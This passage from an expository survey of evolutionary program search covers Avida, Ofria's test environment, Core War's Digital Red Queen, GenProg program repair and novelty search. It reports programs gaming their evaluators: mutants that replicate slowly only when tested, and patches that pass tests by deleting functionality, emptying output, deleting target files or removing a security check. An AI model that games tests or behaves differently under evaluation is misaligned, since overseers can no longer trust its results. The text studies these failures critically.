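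Lenski and colleagues then varied which functions earned a reward.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed because they received no reward for getting part of the way, even though they tested more programs. They averaged 21.5 million different programs, against 12.2 million where all nine functions were rewarded, because their programs stayed short and reproduced quickly. Rewarding intermediate steps makes the difference between N<sup>k</sup> and kN attempts described in the discussion of Friedberg's machine, and the experiment supports Minsky's view that a learning system needs a graded sequence of problems.

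Some simpler functions had to be rewarded for EQU to evolve, but no particular one did. The middle row covers all 36 ways of withholding the reward from one or two of the eight simpler functions, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved at least once under each of the 36, and the overall rate of 34% is not clearly different from the 46% in the first row.

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that could be built from simpler rewarded ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. The reply seems right for biology, since they were testing whether evolution can build a complex feature when useful intermediate ones exist. But the complaint still applies for someone who wants to find programs. Although the experimenters did not have to know the route to the complex function, they had to know nine functions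 and rank them by difficulty, much as a user of genetic programming has to choose the building blocks.

Lenski and colleagues could reconstruct the route to EQU because the computer had recorded every ancestor. In one population they studied closely, EQU appeared after 111 steps at which an offspring differed genetically from its parent. Of these, 45 increased fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 reduced it. The step just before EQU destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had that version of the program. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first organism that could perform EQU, it lost that ability. The mutation had therefore been a necessary *stepping stone*, a change of little or no value in itself that leads to something valuable later. EQU depended on a harmful preceding mutation in three of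 the 23 successful populations. A stricter rule that discarded every program worse than its parent would have blocked those three routes to EQU.

### Ofria's test environment

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers, describes the trouble that Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, had when studying how organisms adapt to high mutation rates. Organisms can become robust, so that mutations do less damage, but they can also compensate by performing tasks and copying themselves faster. Ofria wanted to observe only the robustness, so he tried to remove every mutation that made an organism copy faster.

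Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication speed in a separate test environment. Ofria expected this to stop speeds in the main population from rising, but they levelled out for a while and then began to climb again.

This happened because the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some mutants contained code that stopped replication when those inputs appeared, so they seemed not to replicate in the test. The system let them through, and they copied themselves quickly in the main environment. Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution that the organisms met in the main environment. This helped, but replication speeds still rose, now because organisms were using the random inputs to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. An organism that performs a task half the time has an even chance of not performing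 it during the test.

A rough calculation shows why this was enough. Suppose the test removes half of these mutants, and the survivors multiply by 1.5 per generation relative to the rest of the population. After two generations they have grown by a factor of 2.25, which more than makes up for the half removed. A lineage is tested only when it mutates, but it benefits from faster copying in every generation.

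Neither evasion requires an organism to know it is being tested. Mutation produces variants that are fast everywhere, variants that are slow everywhere, and a few whose speed differs between the two environments. The test removes the variants that are fast everywhere. Of the rest, those that are slow only in the test have the most offspring, so repeated testing selects for them. They are evaluator exploits by the definition used earlier, although this evaluator existed only to keep unwanted programs out. A stricter test on the same inputs would not have helped, because their measured speed was already zero.

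Ofria eventually succeeded by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the main population and removing any organism as soon as it tried to copy itself faster than its ancestors had. Organisms could no longer escape removal by behaving differently in the test environment, because he now measured their speed in the main environment, where copying faster was an advantage. Lehman and colleagues give no figures for the episode, so it shows how such evasion can happen but not how often. The remedy depended on Ofria being able to observe the unwanted behaviour directly and immediately, which a designer can't always do.

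### Core War and the Digital Red Queen

Core War, whose language Ray had criticised, is a programming game that dates from 1984. Players write programs called warriors, and a simulator loads them at random positions into a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. The simulator executes the warriors' instructions in turn. A warrior may overwrite any cell, including those holding another warrior's code. A process that tries to execute an instruction called DAT dies, so a warrior can win by placing DATs in cells its opponent is about to execute. Some warriors scatter DATs through the memory, others first scan for their opponent, and others copy themselves so widely that they are hard to eliminate.

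Ray thought that Core War programs were unlikely to be able to evolve. In the following decades, people did evolve some with genetic programming, mostly in small memories. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) kept Core War's brittle language, Redcode, but got past the difficulty by having a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, propose the mutations instead of making them at random. The model receives a short Redcode manual, an existing warrior, and an instruction to modify the warrior in ways that could improve its performance.

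The name refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. Biologists use the same name for the hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors and parasites do. The method turns this into a series of rounds:

```
champions = [a starting warrior]
repeat for each round:
    evolve many new warriors, scoring each one
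        in battle against all of champions
    add the best new warrior to champions
```

Within a round, the search uses MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best warrior found for each kind of behaviour. In a battle of N warriors lasting T time steps, each step is worth N/T points, which the surviving warriors share equally. A warrior can therefore gain by staying alive and by eliminating others. In a battle between two warriors, each gets 1 point if both survive to the end. If one kills the other halfway through, it gets 1.5 points and the loser gets 0.5.

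Kumar and colleagues first tried single rounds. They took 294 warriors written by people and ran a separate search of 1,000 iterations against each.

| Evolved or generated warriors | Human warriors overcome |
|---|---|
| One warrior written by the model, without evolution | 1.7% beaten, on average |
| Eight such warriors together | 22.1% beaten |
| All the evolved warriors together | 89.1% beaten, 96.3% beaten or matched |
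| One evolved warrior | 27.9% beaten or matched, on average |

The 96.3% counts the 283 of 294 human warriors that at least one evolved warrior matched. Each evolved warrior came from a search aimed at one human warrior, so the figure doesn't show near-mastery of the game. (The comparison with eight unevolved warriors is also uneven, because the searches involved far more attempts.) The 27.9% is a better measure of how well a warrior plays. Like the program ADD x, which passed both tests for x², a typical evolved warrior met its criterion, victory over one opponent, without having the wider ability.

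With repeated rounds, nobody has to write new tests to close this gap, because each champion becomes an opponent for later warriors. Kumar and colleagues ran the full method from 96 human warriors and tested the champions in one-on-one battles against 317 held-out human warriors. On average, champions from later rounds beat or matched a larger share of the 317. One champion, chosen as an example, beat 80.1% of them and beat or matched 84.5%.

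Judging programs by whether they win has a known weakness, because A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. A search that tests new programs against only the latest champion can repeat such a cycle forever, with each new program beating the last but no overall improvement. When Kumar and colleagues increased the number of past champions that a new warrior had to face from one to ten, these three-way cycles became 77% less common.

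Champions from different runs also came to behave more alike, though their code remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues described a champion's behaviour by its scores against each of the human opponents, and the variation in these scores between the 96 runs fell over the rounds. They compare this to eyes, which evolved separately in insects and mammals, and suggest that the runs were being drawn towards one general-purpose way of playing. The tendency is weak and shows only in averages over many runs. Some of it may simply reflect the champions' success, since warriors that all beat most opponents can differ only in how they do against the rest.

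### Are any of these systems open-ended?

Ray claimed that evolution in Tierra was open-ended. The best place to look for this is his longest runs in which he favoured neither large nor small creatures. Creatures with about 80 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within one or two million executed instructions, communities dominated by creatures of 400 to 800 instructions replaced them. These communities alternated between long calm periods and chaotic ones, but in runs of up to 2.86 billion executed instructions, Ray never saw one move on to substantially larger or smaller sizes. In a later run of fifteen billion, he found a creature whose copying loop did the work of three passes in one, which programmers call unrolling the loop. This was a clever improvement to something the ancestor could already do.

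Size is a crude measure of novelty, since a community can change a lot while its programs stay the same length. In the 1990s Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and colleagues developed statistics of *evolutionary activity* to measure novelty better. Each component of a system, such as a genotype, has a counter that rises while the component persists. The researchers also run a "neutral shadow" of the system, in which births and deaths happen at the same rates but chance alone decides who survives. If a component lasts much longer than anything in the shadow, it probably survived because it is useful. The researchers then check whether new components of this kind keep arriving and whether activity keeps growing. Bedau and colleagues found unbounded growth in the fossil record, but not in Echo, a simulated ecology designed by the computer scientist John Holland. The method needs no list of desired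 abilities, but it measures how long components persist rather than how capable they are.

The limit is clearer in Avida, where the experimenters fixed the nine rewarded logic functions in advance. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied closely, organisms performed all nine from the 306th step of the lineage onwards. Mutation could still make the organisms more efficient after that, but the experiment was no longer a source of new abilities because no further function could earn a reward.

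The Digital Red Queen has a criterion that changes every round, so its supply of problems can't run out in the same way. But the criterion changes by less and less, because the newest champion is one of two opponents in round 2 and one of twenty in round 20. Kumar and colleagues found that behaviour changed more slowly in later rounds, which they attributed partly to the growing number of old opponents. Champions that converge on one way of playing don't seem novel in the sense that open-endedness requires. The evidence isn't conclusive, because they measured behaviour only against human-written warriors and would have missed a new trick that made a difference only against other evolved warriors.

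*Computational Life*, a 2024 paper by Alakuijala, Evans and colleagues, is sometimes offered as a more hopeful sign. Ray had to write his ancestor by hand, whereas these experiments started with random code. They repeatedly joined two short random programs, ran the result as one program that could rewrite itself, and separated the halves again. Programs that copied themselves tended to arise, followed by more complicated dynamics, even without a fitness function or random mutation. This shows that self-copying programs don't need a designer to get started. The choice of language still mattered, since in another very simple language self-copying programs were possible but did not appear. Having a self-copying program also doesn't ensure that evolution will continue, since Tierra began with one and its communities still settled.

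### Were the machines too small or too simple?

A defender of these experiments can reply that they stopped early because the computers were small. Moynihan makes this argument in a short comment on Tierra in *The Code is Alive*, saying that today's experimenters have "serious compute" and asking what they are waiting for. He offers no evidence, but Ray's own figures give the argument some support.

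The larger computers that Ray used executed about a million Tierran instructions per minute, so a run of 2.86 billion took roughly two days. A present-day desktop computer could probably do it in minutes. The soup was also small. It held about 375 ancestors, which in proportion means only about 75 creatures of 400 instructions, or 40 of 800. In so small a population, chance can easily eliminate a useful variant before it spreads. Longer programs also suffered more copying errors. At Ray's usual rates, an offspring of 800 instructions would contain between 0.3 and 0.8 errors on average, ten times as many as an offspring of the ancestor. Two of his communities died out soon after the dominant creatures had grown from the 400s to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. Ray suspected that their genomes had "melted" because he had not lowered the mutation rate as they grew. The ceiling may therefore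 partly reflect adjustable settings.

More computing has not always helped, however. In preliminary trials, Kumar and colleagues saw no significant gain from larger language models. Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, extended the Digital Red Queen to four linked searches that exchange champions, with the same total number of language model calls. A single search with one model produced warriors that covered 63.0% of the kinds of behaviour the archive distinguishes. Four searches using the same model covered 59.0% between them, and four using four different models covered 80.6%. They did only a few runs, and scores against human warriors overlapped considerably between conditions. But the result suggests that coverage was limited partly by the kinds of mutations a particular model tends to write, which running more copies of it would not change.

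The other half of the reply is that the worlds were too simple, and Ray agreed. He described Tierra's physical environment as "quite simple", with processor time handed out almost uniformly and memory the same everywhere. The creatures had nothing to adapt to except each other and the processor time that copying took. Lenski and colleagues made their world richer by adding nine tasks, and their organisms acquired new abilities, but the experimenters had already thought of those abilities and set rewards for them. A world could instead get its richness from its inhabitants, as Tierra did with its parasites and the Digital Red Queen does with its champions. The experimenter then doesn't have to invent tasks, but gives up control over what the programs become good at.

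## Automated program repair: passing the tests as the measure of success

Someone who wants a program to do a particular job has to specify what counts as success, rather than let the criterion emerge in a simulated world. For existing software, programmers have often already written a usable criterion, a test suite that runs the program on chosen inputs and checks the results. Researchers in automated program repair evolve changes to a faulty program until it passes such a suite. Their best-known system, GenProg, dates from 2009. *Automatic Program Repair with Evolutionary Computation* (Weimer, Forrest and colleagues, 2010) presented it as the first published demonstration that genetic programming could repair ordinary existing programs without special annotations.

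### How GenProg worked

GenProg starts with a faulty program in the language C, a set of tests that the program passes, which represent the behaviour to keep, and at least one test that it fails because of the bug. In 2012, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, described an improved version that works as follows:

1. It runs the tests and records which statements of the program each test reaches. A statement that only failing tests reach gets a weight of 1, one that both kinds of test reach gets 0.1, and one that no test reaches gets 0.
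2. It creates 40 patches, each a list of edits to the original program. For each edit it picks a statement at random, favouring high weights, and with equal chances deletes it, inserts another statement in front of it, or replaces it with another statement.
3. It applies each patch and scores the resulting program on the tests.
4. It picks high-scoring patches as parents. Crossover joins the edit lists of two parents and drops each edit with a probability of one half.
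5. It mutates every parent and child once more and returns to step 3. It stops when a program passes every test, or after ten generations or 12 hours.

The original version of GenProg swapped pairs of statements instead of replacing one, but swaps proved up to ten times less successful than the other edits. GenProg copies every statement it inserts from elsewhere in the same program, on the assumption that the program probably does the right thing somewhere.

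The fitness function counts passed tests, and a test that the original program failed counts double. Suppose there are 50 tests that the faulty program passes and one that it fails. The faulty program then scores 50 and a complete repair scores 52. A patch that makes the failing test pass but breaks three others scores 47 + 2 = 49, which is worse than doing nothing. (To save time, GenProg scores candidates on the failing tests and a random sample of the rest, and runs the full suite only on those that do best.)

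### Fifty-five repairs for $403

Le Goues and colleagues tried GenProg on 105 defects in eight open-source programs, which had a total of 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. They found the defects by searching each project's history for changes that made the program pass tests it had previously failed. For each defect, they ran ten searches in parallel on rented machines. GenProg found a patch that it accepted for 55 of the 105 defects, after 96 minutes on average. The computing cost $403, or $7.32 per repair including failed searches. The paper's subtitle gives the figure as $8 per bug.

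Le Goues and colleagues counted any patch that passed the tests as a repair. When they let every search run to the end, they collected 318 distinct patches, and acknowledged that they had not inspected them all. They closely compared two patches with the programmers' own fixes, and suggested that GenProg's repairs were often functionally equivalent. Robert O'Callahan, who led work on Mozilla's page-layout engine, told them that the price of these repairs would be "incredibly cheap" if it carried over to his project, but cautioned that a fix must be the right one.

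### What the patches did

Three years later, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, applied the published patches, recompiled the programs and checked whether their outputs were correct. They also examined two related systems: RSRepair, which uses random search instead of evolution, and AE, which tries to avoid testing equivalent patches twice. They called a patch *plausible* if the patched program produced the correct output for every input in the test suite, and *correct* if it removed the defect.

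| System | Patches examined | Plausible | Plausible, but only removed functionality | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 |

GenProg's five correct patches repaired two of the 105 defects. At $403, that is about $200 per correct repair. One of the two patches that Le Goues and colleagues had discussed in detail was among the correct ones, while the other came from a separate experiment in which GenProg had human hints. (Qi and colleagues also found that 36 of the 105 "defects" were not bugs at all, because the developers had deliberately changed what the program did.)

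Nearly three quarters of GenProg's patches gave wrong outputs on the same inputs that GenProg had used to accept them. Of these 304 patches, 275 were for two programs, the image-processing library libtiff and the interpreter for PHP, a web programming language. In libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which normally signals success, and did not check the image. PHP's developers had written the test-running script in PHP, and GenProg ran it with the patched interpreter, so a patch could change the script's behaviour as well as the program's. If the interpreter crashed, GenProg discarded the part of the exit status that recorded the crash and counted the test as passed.

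Weimer (2013) had already described this fault in a conference talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. He explained that GenProg's "fix" was a version of PHP that always crashed.

Even with sound test scripts, deleting code is a good way to pass tests. Qi and colleagues report that the test exposing a bug was often the only one that used the affected feature. Suppose a program can hold files of up to 1,000 bytes, but a programmer mistakenly wrote a check that rejects anything over 100 bytes. The tests use files of 20, 80 and 500 bytes.

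| Version | 20 and 80 bytes | 500 bytes | 5,000 bytes (untested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty program | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Limit changed to 1,000 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Check deleted | accepts | accepts | writes past the end of its memory |

The correct patch and the deletion get the same perfect score. GenProg can make the deletion in one edit, but it can't change 100 to 1,000 because it only moves whole statements around. To make the correct patch, it would have to find the right check elsewhere in the program.

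Something similar happened in libtiff, where the original code had a faulty check against integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space reserved for it. The patches removed the check, reopening a security hole from an earlier version that let a remote attacker run their own code. In another program, the patches removed an overly strict check that had prevented a buffer overflow, the error in the last row of the table. Some patches left programs unable to do standard jobs such as decompressing files. Others were easier to defend, including two that eliminated memory errors by never releasing the memory. Qi and colleagues note that human programmers also do this when a bug is hard to find.

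Weimer joked in his talk that "only attackers and bugs care about unspecified, untested behavior," and attackers would have had good reason to care about such behavior in libtiff.

### Kali, which can only remove functionality

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a repair system that only removes functionality. It ranks the program's statements by how likely they are to be related to the bug and works through the top 500. It first tries forcing each `if` condition to be always true or always false, then inserting a `return` so that the function stops early, and finally deleting statements. It accepts a patch if the program's output is correct on every test in the suite. Kali has no population and no crossover, and it had at most 1,700 candidates to try for each defect it patched. The earlier systems seem to have had tens of thousands, even though their users had to tell them which source file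 to change.

Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for three. GenProg had found plausible patches for 18 and correct ones for two, and AE had matched Kali on both counts. The difference between two and three correct patches is too small to rank the systems, but Kali is useful as a control, much as random search was when Minsky assessed Friedberg's machine. If trying a short list of deletions works as well as GenProg, GenProg's results are not evidence that its evolutionary search contributes anything.

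The fitness function helps explain why. Most of the 105 defects had only one failing test, so a patch could score better than the original program only by passing that test. Until the search found such a patch, it had no partial progress to build on, which is Minsky's flat ground again. RSRepair's developers had reported that random search found patches faster than GenProg and with fewer trials.

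The re-examination warrants some caution because Fan Long and Martin Rinard, who co-wrote it, had developed competing repair systems, and because all its results come from one set of defects. But the GenProg team had chosen that set, and Qi and colleagues published a test that exposes the fault in each GenProg and AE patch they judged plausible but incorrect, so readers can check those judgments. They also cite a separate study of GenProg, Kali and a third system on Java programs, in which only 8 of 42 plausible patches were undoubtedly correct.

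Kali's patches often changed the same line or function as the developers' own fix, so they could help a programmer find the bug. Qi and colleagues recommended them for this purpose rather than as repairs.

### The empty list and the deleted files

The GenProg researchers had collected their own examples of tests that failed as a measure of success. Weimer compared automated repair to a child who gets into the bath when told to, then objects that nobody mentioned washing.

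Lehman and colleagues tell two of these stories. In the first, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave GenProg a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, with tests that measured whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list. An empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so the program got a perfect score. The tests didn't check that the output contained the same numbers as the input, so a program that always returned the list 1, 2, 3 would also have passed.

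In the second story, the fitness function rewarded programs for how closely their output matched a target output stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the target files when it ran, and the test function gave every program a perfect score when those files were missing. Lehman and colleagues trace this episode to *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, in which Schulte, Forrest and Weimer evolved repairs in low-level code instead of C.

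The exploit that returned an empty list left the evaluator working as written, and a program that really sorted would have tied with it, whereas the exploit that deleted the files disabled the evaluator. From then on every program had the top score, so selection could not favor better programs.

They also need different remedies. A test that checks for missing numbers is enough to catch the empty list. More tests of the old kind would not have stopped the deletion, because a program that can delete one target file can delete the next. The researchers have to keep the targets where candidate programs can't write to them. The PHP failure resembled the deletion more than the empty list, because there too the candidate could interfere with the code that tested it.

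A limit on processor time was meant to stop programs that never finish, but it didn't stop other candidates that slept forever, because sleeping uses no processor time. Some sent the developers so much email that Amazon, which hosted the programs, suspected a spammer.

Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 that researchers sent in after a call for surprising results, so the collection can't show how common such exploits are. The 2015 count of patches is better evidence of that, at least for GenProg and related tools.

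### Better tests and other remedies

One could reply that better tests would have produced better repairs. Lehman and colleagues say that in all their repair stories, changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to properly repaired programs. In Weimer's example from GenProg's first days, a small web server had a bug that let attackers take it over by sending it data. With five tests, GenProg removed the server's ability to receive data in that way. After the researchers added a sixth, it produced a high-quality repair. Of the 11 defects in the two original GenProg papers, however, Qi and colleagues found correct patches for only two, both in example programs of fewer than 30 lines.

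They also tested the reply directly. They corrected the faulty test scripts, added tests that exposed each of the wrong patches, and repeated every GenProg run that had produced one. The new runs produced 13 patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After the researchers added two more tests to expose these patches, GenProg found no patches.

For a user this is still an improvement, because having no patch is better than having a wrong one that looks right. But the stronger tests did not help GenProg find repairs. One explanation is that its edits could not express the repairs. SPR, a system by Long and Rinard with a richer set of edits, could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could express only three of those patches. Weimer had expressed the quality of a repair as the minimum of the quality of the technique and that of the test suite. The test suite limited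 the original experiments, and the technique probably limited the repeated runs.

Weimer also suggested some simple checks on the tests themselves. Before using a test for automated repair, check whether a program that is empty, loops forever, or always crashes would pass it. A test that passes unless a certain bad phrase appears in the output fails this check, because an empty program prints nothing and so passes the test.

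*Held-out tests* can catch a bad patch even when nobody knows how to improve the suite. The tests that Qi and colleagues wrote to expose wrong patches were held out at first. Once added to the suite, they became part of the criterion, and the 13 new patches passed them but were still wrong. ClearView, a system that repaired the Firefox browser while it was running, had a more independent check. A hostile team attacked Firefox through ten security holes and also chose 57 harmless web pages that were new to ClearView. The patches blocked the attacks on nine of the holes, and the patched browser displayed all 57 pages correctly.

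Long and Rinard's Prophet learns from a large database of past changes to open-source programs what successful human patches look like, and it first tries the candidates that most resemble them. It found correct patches for 14 of the 105 defects. The first patch SPR found was correct for 12 defects without this learned ranking, so most of the gain over GenProg's two seems to have come from the richer edits.

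Language models now write patches too. They have learned from a great deal of human code and can write statements that appear nowhere in the faulty program, so they avoid GenProg's main restriction. But a better source of patches doesn't make the tests stronger. SWE-bench, a benchmark for comparing how well these models repair real software, also accepts a patch when the tests pass, and some of its tests are flawed.

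The remaining safeguard is human review, which the GenProg researchers always assumed. Le Goues and colleagues wrote that developers must inspect and validate each patch, and Weimer, Forrest and colleagues later conceded in *Trusted Software Repair for System Resiliency* that the most scalable repair techniques can be the hardest to trust. People write bad patches too. Le Goues and colleagues cite a survey of 2,000 operating system fixes that found between 14% and 24% were incorrect.

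Reviewers also have to ask whether a patch is correct. Fry, Landau and Weimer gave developers some of GenProg's patches and found that the developers could maintain the patched code as accurately as code with human patches, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues later pointed out that this result is easier to understand given that most of the patches simply deleted something. The study's questions were about maintenance, and there is no sign that any of the developers noticed that the patches were wrong.

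## Novelty search: selecting programs for being different

GenProg's score usually stayed flat until a patch happened to pass the one failing test, so it gave the search no guidance. A score can also rise steadily while the search moves away from every solution. Researchers call such a fitness function *deceptive*. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), Lehman and Stanley, two computer scientists at the University of Central Florida, argued that pursuing an objective can therefore keep a search from ever reaching it, and proposed leaving the objective out of selection. Their method, *novelty search*, selects programs for behaving differently from earlier ones.

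### Stepping stones that don't resemble the goal

A fitness function normally measures how close a program comes to the goal, so it doesn't favour intermediate programs that could lead to the goal but are still far from it, as they often are. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a simulated two-legged robot that has to walk as far as it can in 15 seconds. Nearly every random controller makes the robot fall over at once. The best score goes to the controller that makes it topple furthest, and improving on a long topple doesn't lead to walking. A controller that swings the legs back and forth has part of what walking requires, but selection discards it if it makes the robot fall sooner.

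They ran this experiment 50 times with each kind of selection. When they rewarded distance, over 40% of the runs ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps. When they rewarded novelty, 80% of the runs found a rhythmic gait, and the robots walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres when they rewarded distance.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, draw further support from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Visitors could continue from any published picture, and they eventually arrived at recognisable faces, cars and butterflies. The site kept every picture's ancestry, and the close ancestors of a car mostly didn't look like a car, because people had picked them for other reasons. When researchers made such pictures the target of a search, the same software couldn't effectively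 find them again. Stanley has shown the results of one attempt to re-create a skull, and he called them terrible after 30,000 generations. He argues that a better measure of resemblance would make the results worse, because the skull's ancestors didn't look like skulls.

But nobody on Picbreeder had set out to find a skull. Visitors found some of the countless pictures that people would recognise, and those who tried to find a particular kind were often frustrated. Finding remarkable things without a common goal is different from finding a particular thing on request.

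Lehman and Stanley's definition of deception also makes their thesis too easy to defend. They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary search won't solve it in a reasonable time. Almost by definition, this includes ambitious problems and problems like Herman's, where the score gave the search no guidance. The claim worth testing is that following the score leads the search away from a solution.

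A designer who can foresee the stepping stones to a goal can reward each of them, as Lenski and colleagues did in Avida. Lehman and Stanley object that nobody may know the stepping stones to an ambitious goal in advance. The Avida results weaken this objection somewhat, because EQU could still evolve when any one or two of the simpler functions went unrewarded, so a rough guess at the steps was enough. But any programmer could break EQU into simpler functions on paper, so its steps were easier to guess than those of an ambitious goal may be.

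### The novelty score

Novelty search needs a description of each program's *behaviour*, meaning what it does rather than how its code looks, and a distance between behaviours. It compares each new program with the current population and with an *archive*, which here stores earlier programs that were highly novel when they appeared. The novelty of a program x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours among them:

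ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ<sub>1</sub>) + … + dist(x, μ<sub>k</sub>)]

where μ<sub>1</sub> is the nearest neighbour, μ<sub>2</sub> the second nearest, and so on. A program in a crowded region of behaviour gets a low score and one in an empty region gets a high score. The rest of the evolutionary loop stays as it was, though the search still has to check each program against the goal to know when to stop.

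Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) in a maze and the goal lies at (10, 0), behind a wall. A robot's behaviour is the point where it ends up, and dist is the squared distance between two points. Four earlier robots ended at (0, 0), (7, 0), (8, 0) and (8, 1), the last three in a dead end beside the wall. We now evaluate two new robots, with k = 3.

| New robot ends at | Distance from goal | Squared distances to three nearest neighbours | Novelty |
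|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 1), in the dead end | 3.2 | 1, 1, 2 | 1.3 |
| (0, 6), in a side passage | 11.7 | 36, 85, 89 | 70 |

A search that rewards closeness to the goal selects the robot in the dead end. The other robot ended further from the goal than a robot that never moves, but it is the stepping stone to the goal if the side passage leads round the wall. Its novelty advantage is temporary, because once three more robots have ended within one unit of (0, 6), the next one to stop there scores at most 1. A robot then has to go somewhere else to score well.

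### Mazes and program trees

Lehman and Stanley tried this with robots in two simulated mazes. Small neural networks steered the robots, using six sensors for distance to the walls and four for direction of the goal. They ran the same evolutionary algorithm with three kinds of selection, for up to 250,000 evaluations per run. In the hard maze, a robot has to move well away from the goal before it can get there.

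| Selection by | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Chance | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

Even in the medium maze, rewarding closeness took three times as many evaluations as rewarding novelty. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness did no better than chance, as we would expect if the score was leading robots into dead ends. Minsky had demanded that Friedberg's machine be compared with chance, and novelty search does better than chance, which the machine's success numbers did not.

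*Efficiently Evolving Programs Through The Search For Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2010) extended the method from neural networks to program trees of the kind that Koza evolved. The tasks were a deceptive maze and the artificial ant, a standard problem in which a program guides an ant along a broken trail of food. Novelty search outperformed ordinary genetic programming on both, and it evolved smaller trees in every variation of the tasks. One possible reason for the smaller trees is that useless code, which protects programs from disruption by crossover, is less of an advantage when selection rewards children for behaving differently from their parents.

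A later experiment used 360 random mazes. The programs could turn left, turn right, move forward, and choose between two actions according to whether a wall or the goal lay ahead. Lehman and Stanley made ten runs per maze with each of three kinds of selection, and novelty search solved significantly more mazes than the other two. But all three did worse as the mazes got harder, and none could reliably solve more than a few of the mazes whose shortest path exceeded 80 steps. Lehman and Stanley accept that novelty search also struggles to reach specific ambitious goals, and suggest that beyond some level of complexity it may be futile to aim for such a goal from a random start.

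### What the behaviour measure brings back

The designer still has to choose which differences in behaviour count. Lehman and Stanley described a robot by its end point because the task was to reach a certain place, and they tested how much this choice mattered. Recording 200 positions along the robot's route did not significantly harm the search. When they divided the maze into only 16 squares, the search still worked but was about three times slower. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, the search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. A robot in a dead end counted as identical to any robot at the same distance in another part of the maze, so the search could miss intermediate behaviours that lead to the goal.

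In the walking experiment, the measure of behaviour was even closer to the designer's aim. It recorded the robot's position at each second. Robots that fall at once all end near the start, so the emptiest region is far away and reachable only by walking. The formula for novelty contains no goal, but with this measure a robot that walks further than all the others is bound to score well.

A badly chosen measure can also lead novelty search to pass over the correct program. Suppose the archive already contains ADD x, and we describe each squaring program by its outputs on the two tested inputs. ADD x and the correct program give the same outputs on those inputs, so the distance between them is zero, and novelty search is more likely to keep a program that gives a new wrong answer.

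An unbounded space of behaviours causes a different problem. In the same small language, ADD 1 repeated n times gives the constant n, so a search could keep finding new behaviours forever without getting any nearer to x². Lehman and Stanley had a similar problem when they removed two of the hard maze's outer walls. Robots could then end up anywhere in the empty space outside, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, so its earlier success evidently depended heavily on the walls. Rewarding closeness to the goal did no better, succeeding in 2 of 100 runs.

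The novelty score also doesn't separate useful behaviour from harmful behaviour. A patched program that deletes its user's files could score highly because it behaves very differently from one that prints a wrong number. This is an advantage when someone is looking for harmful behaviour, and Lehman and Stanley cite work in which novelty search found hidden bugs in models of software. Anyone who wants to use the evolved programs needs some condition besides novelty.

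### A minimum that every survivor must meet

One such condition is a *minimal criterion*. Programs that fail it can't reproduce, and selection ranks the rest by novelty alone. Lehman and Stanley took the idea from nature, where organisms live in very different ways but must all reproduce for their lineages to continue. In the maze without outer walls, the criterion might be that a robot must end inside the maze, so robots that ended in the empty space outside couldn't reproduce, however novel their behavior.

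A minimum requirement can be useful even if programs aren't ranked. In Schulte and colleagues' experiment with planted bugs, variants only had to pass the available tests, and some that did also passed the withheld tests.

If no program in the starting population meets the minimal criterion, selection has no programs to choose from, and if the criterion is nearly as hard to meet as the goal, the original difficulty returns. Like any other criterion, it can also admit programs that it should exclude. The patches that removed libtiff's security check, for example, would have met a minimum of passing the tests.

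### MAP-Elites: the best program of each kind

*Quality diversity* is the search for the best program of each behavioural kind instead of the single best program. It keeps the fitness function but restricts which programs compete with each other. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced its best-known method, MAP-Elites, in 2015. The user chooses a few features of behaviour and divides each into intervals, which gives a grid of cells. The search then runs as follows:

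```
grid = empty cells
put some random programs into their cells
repeat until time runs out:
    parent = occupant of a randomly chosen filled cell
    child  = vary(parent)
    score, cell = evaluate(child)
    if cell is empty, or child beats its occupant:
        put child in cell
return the whole grid
```

Suppose we want fast sorting programs, and we divide them by the length of their code and by how much memory they use.

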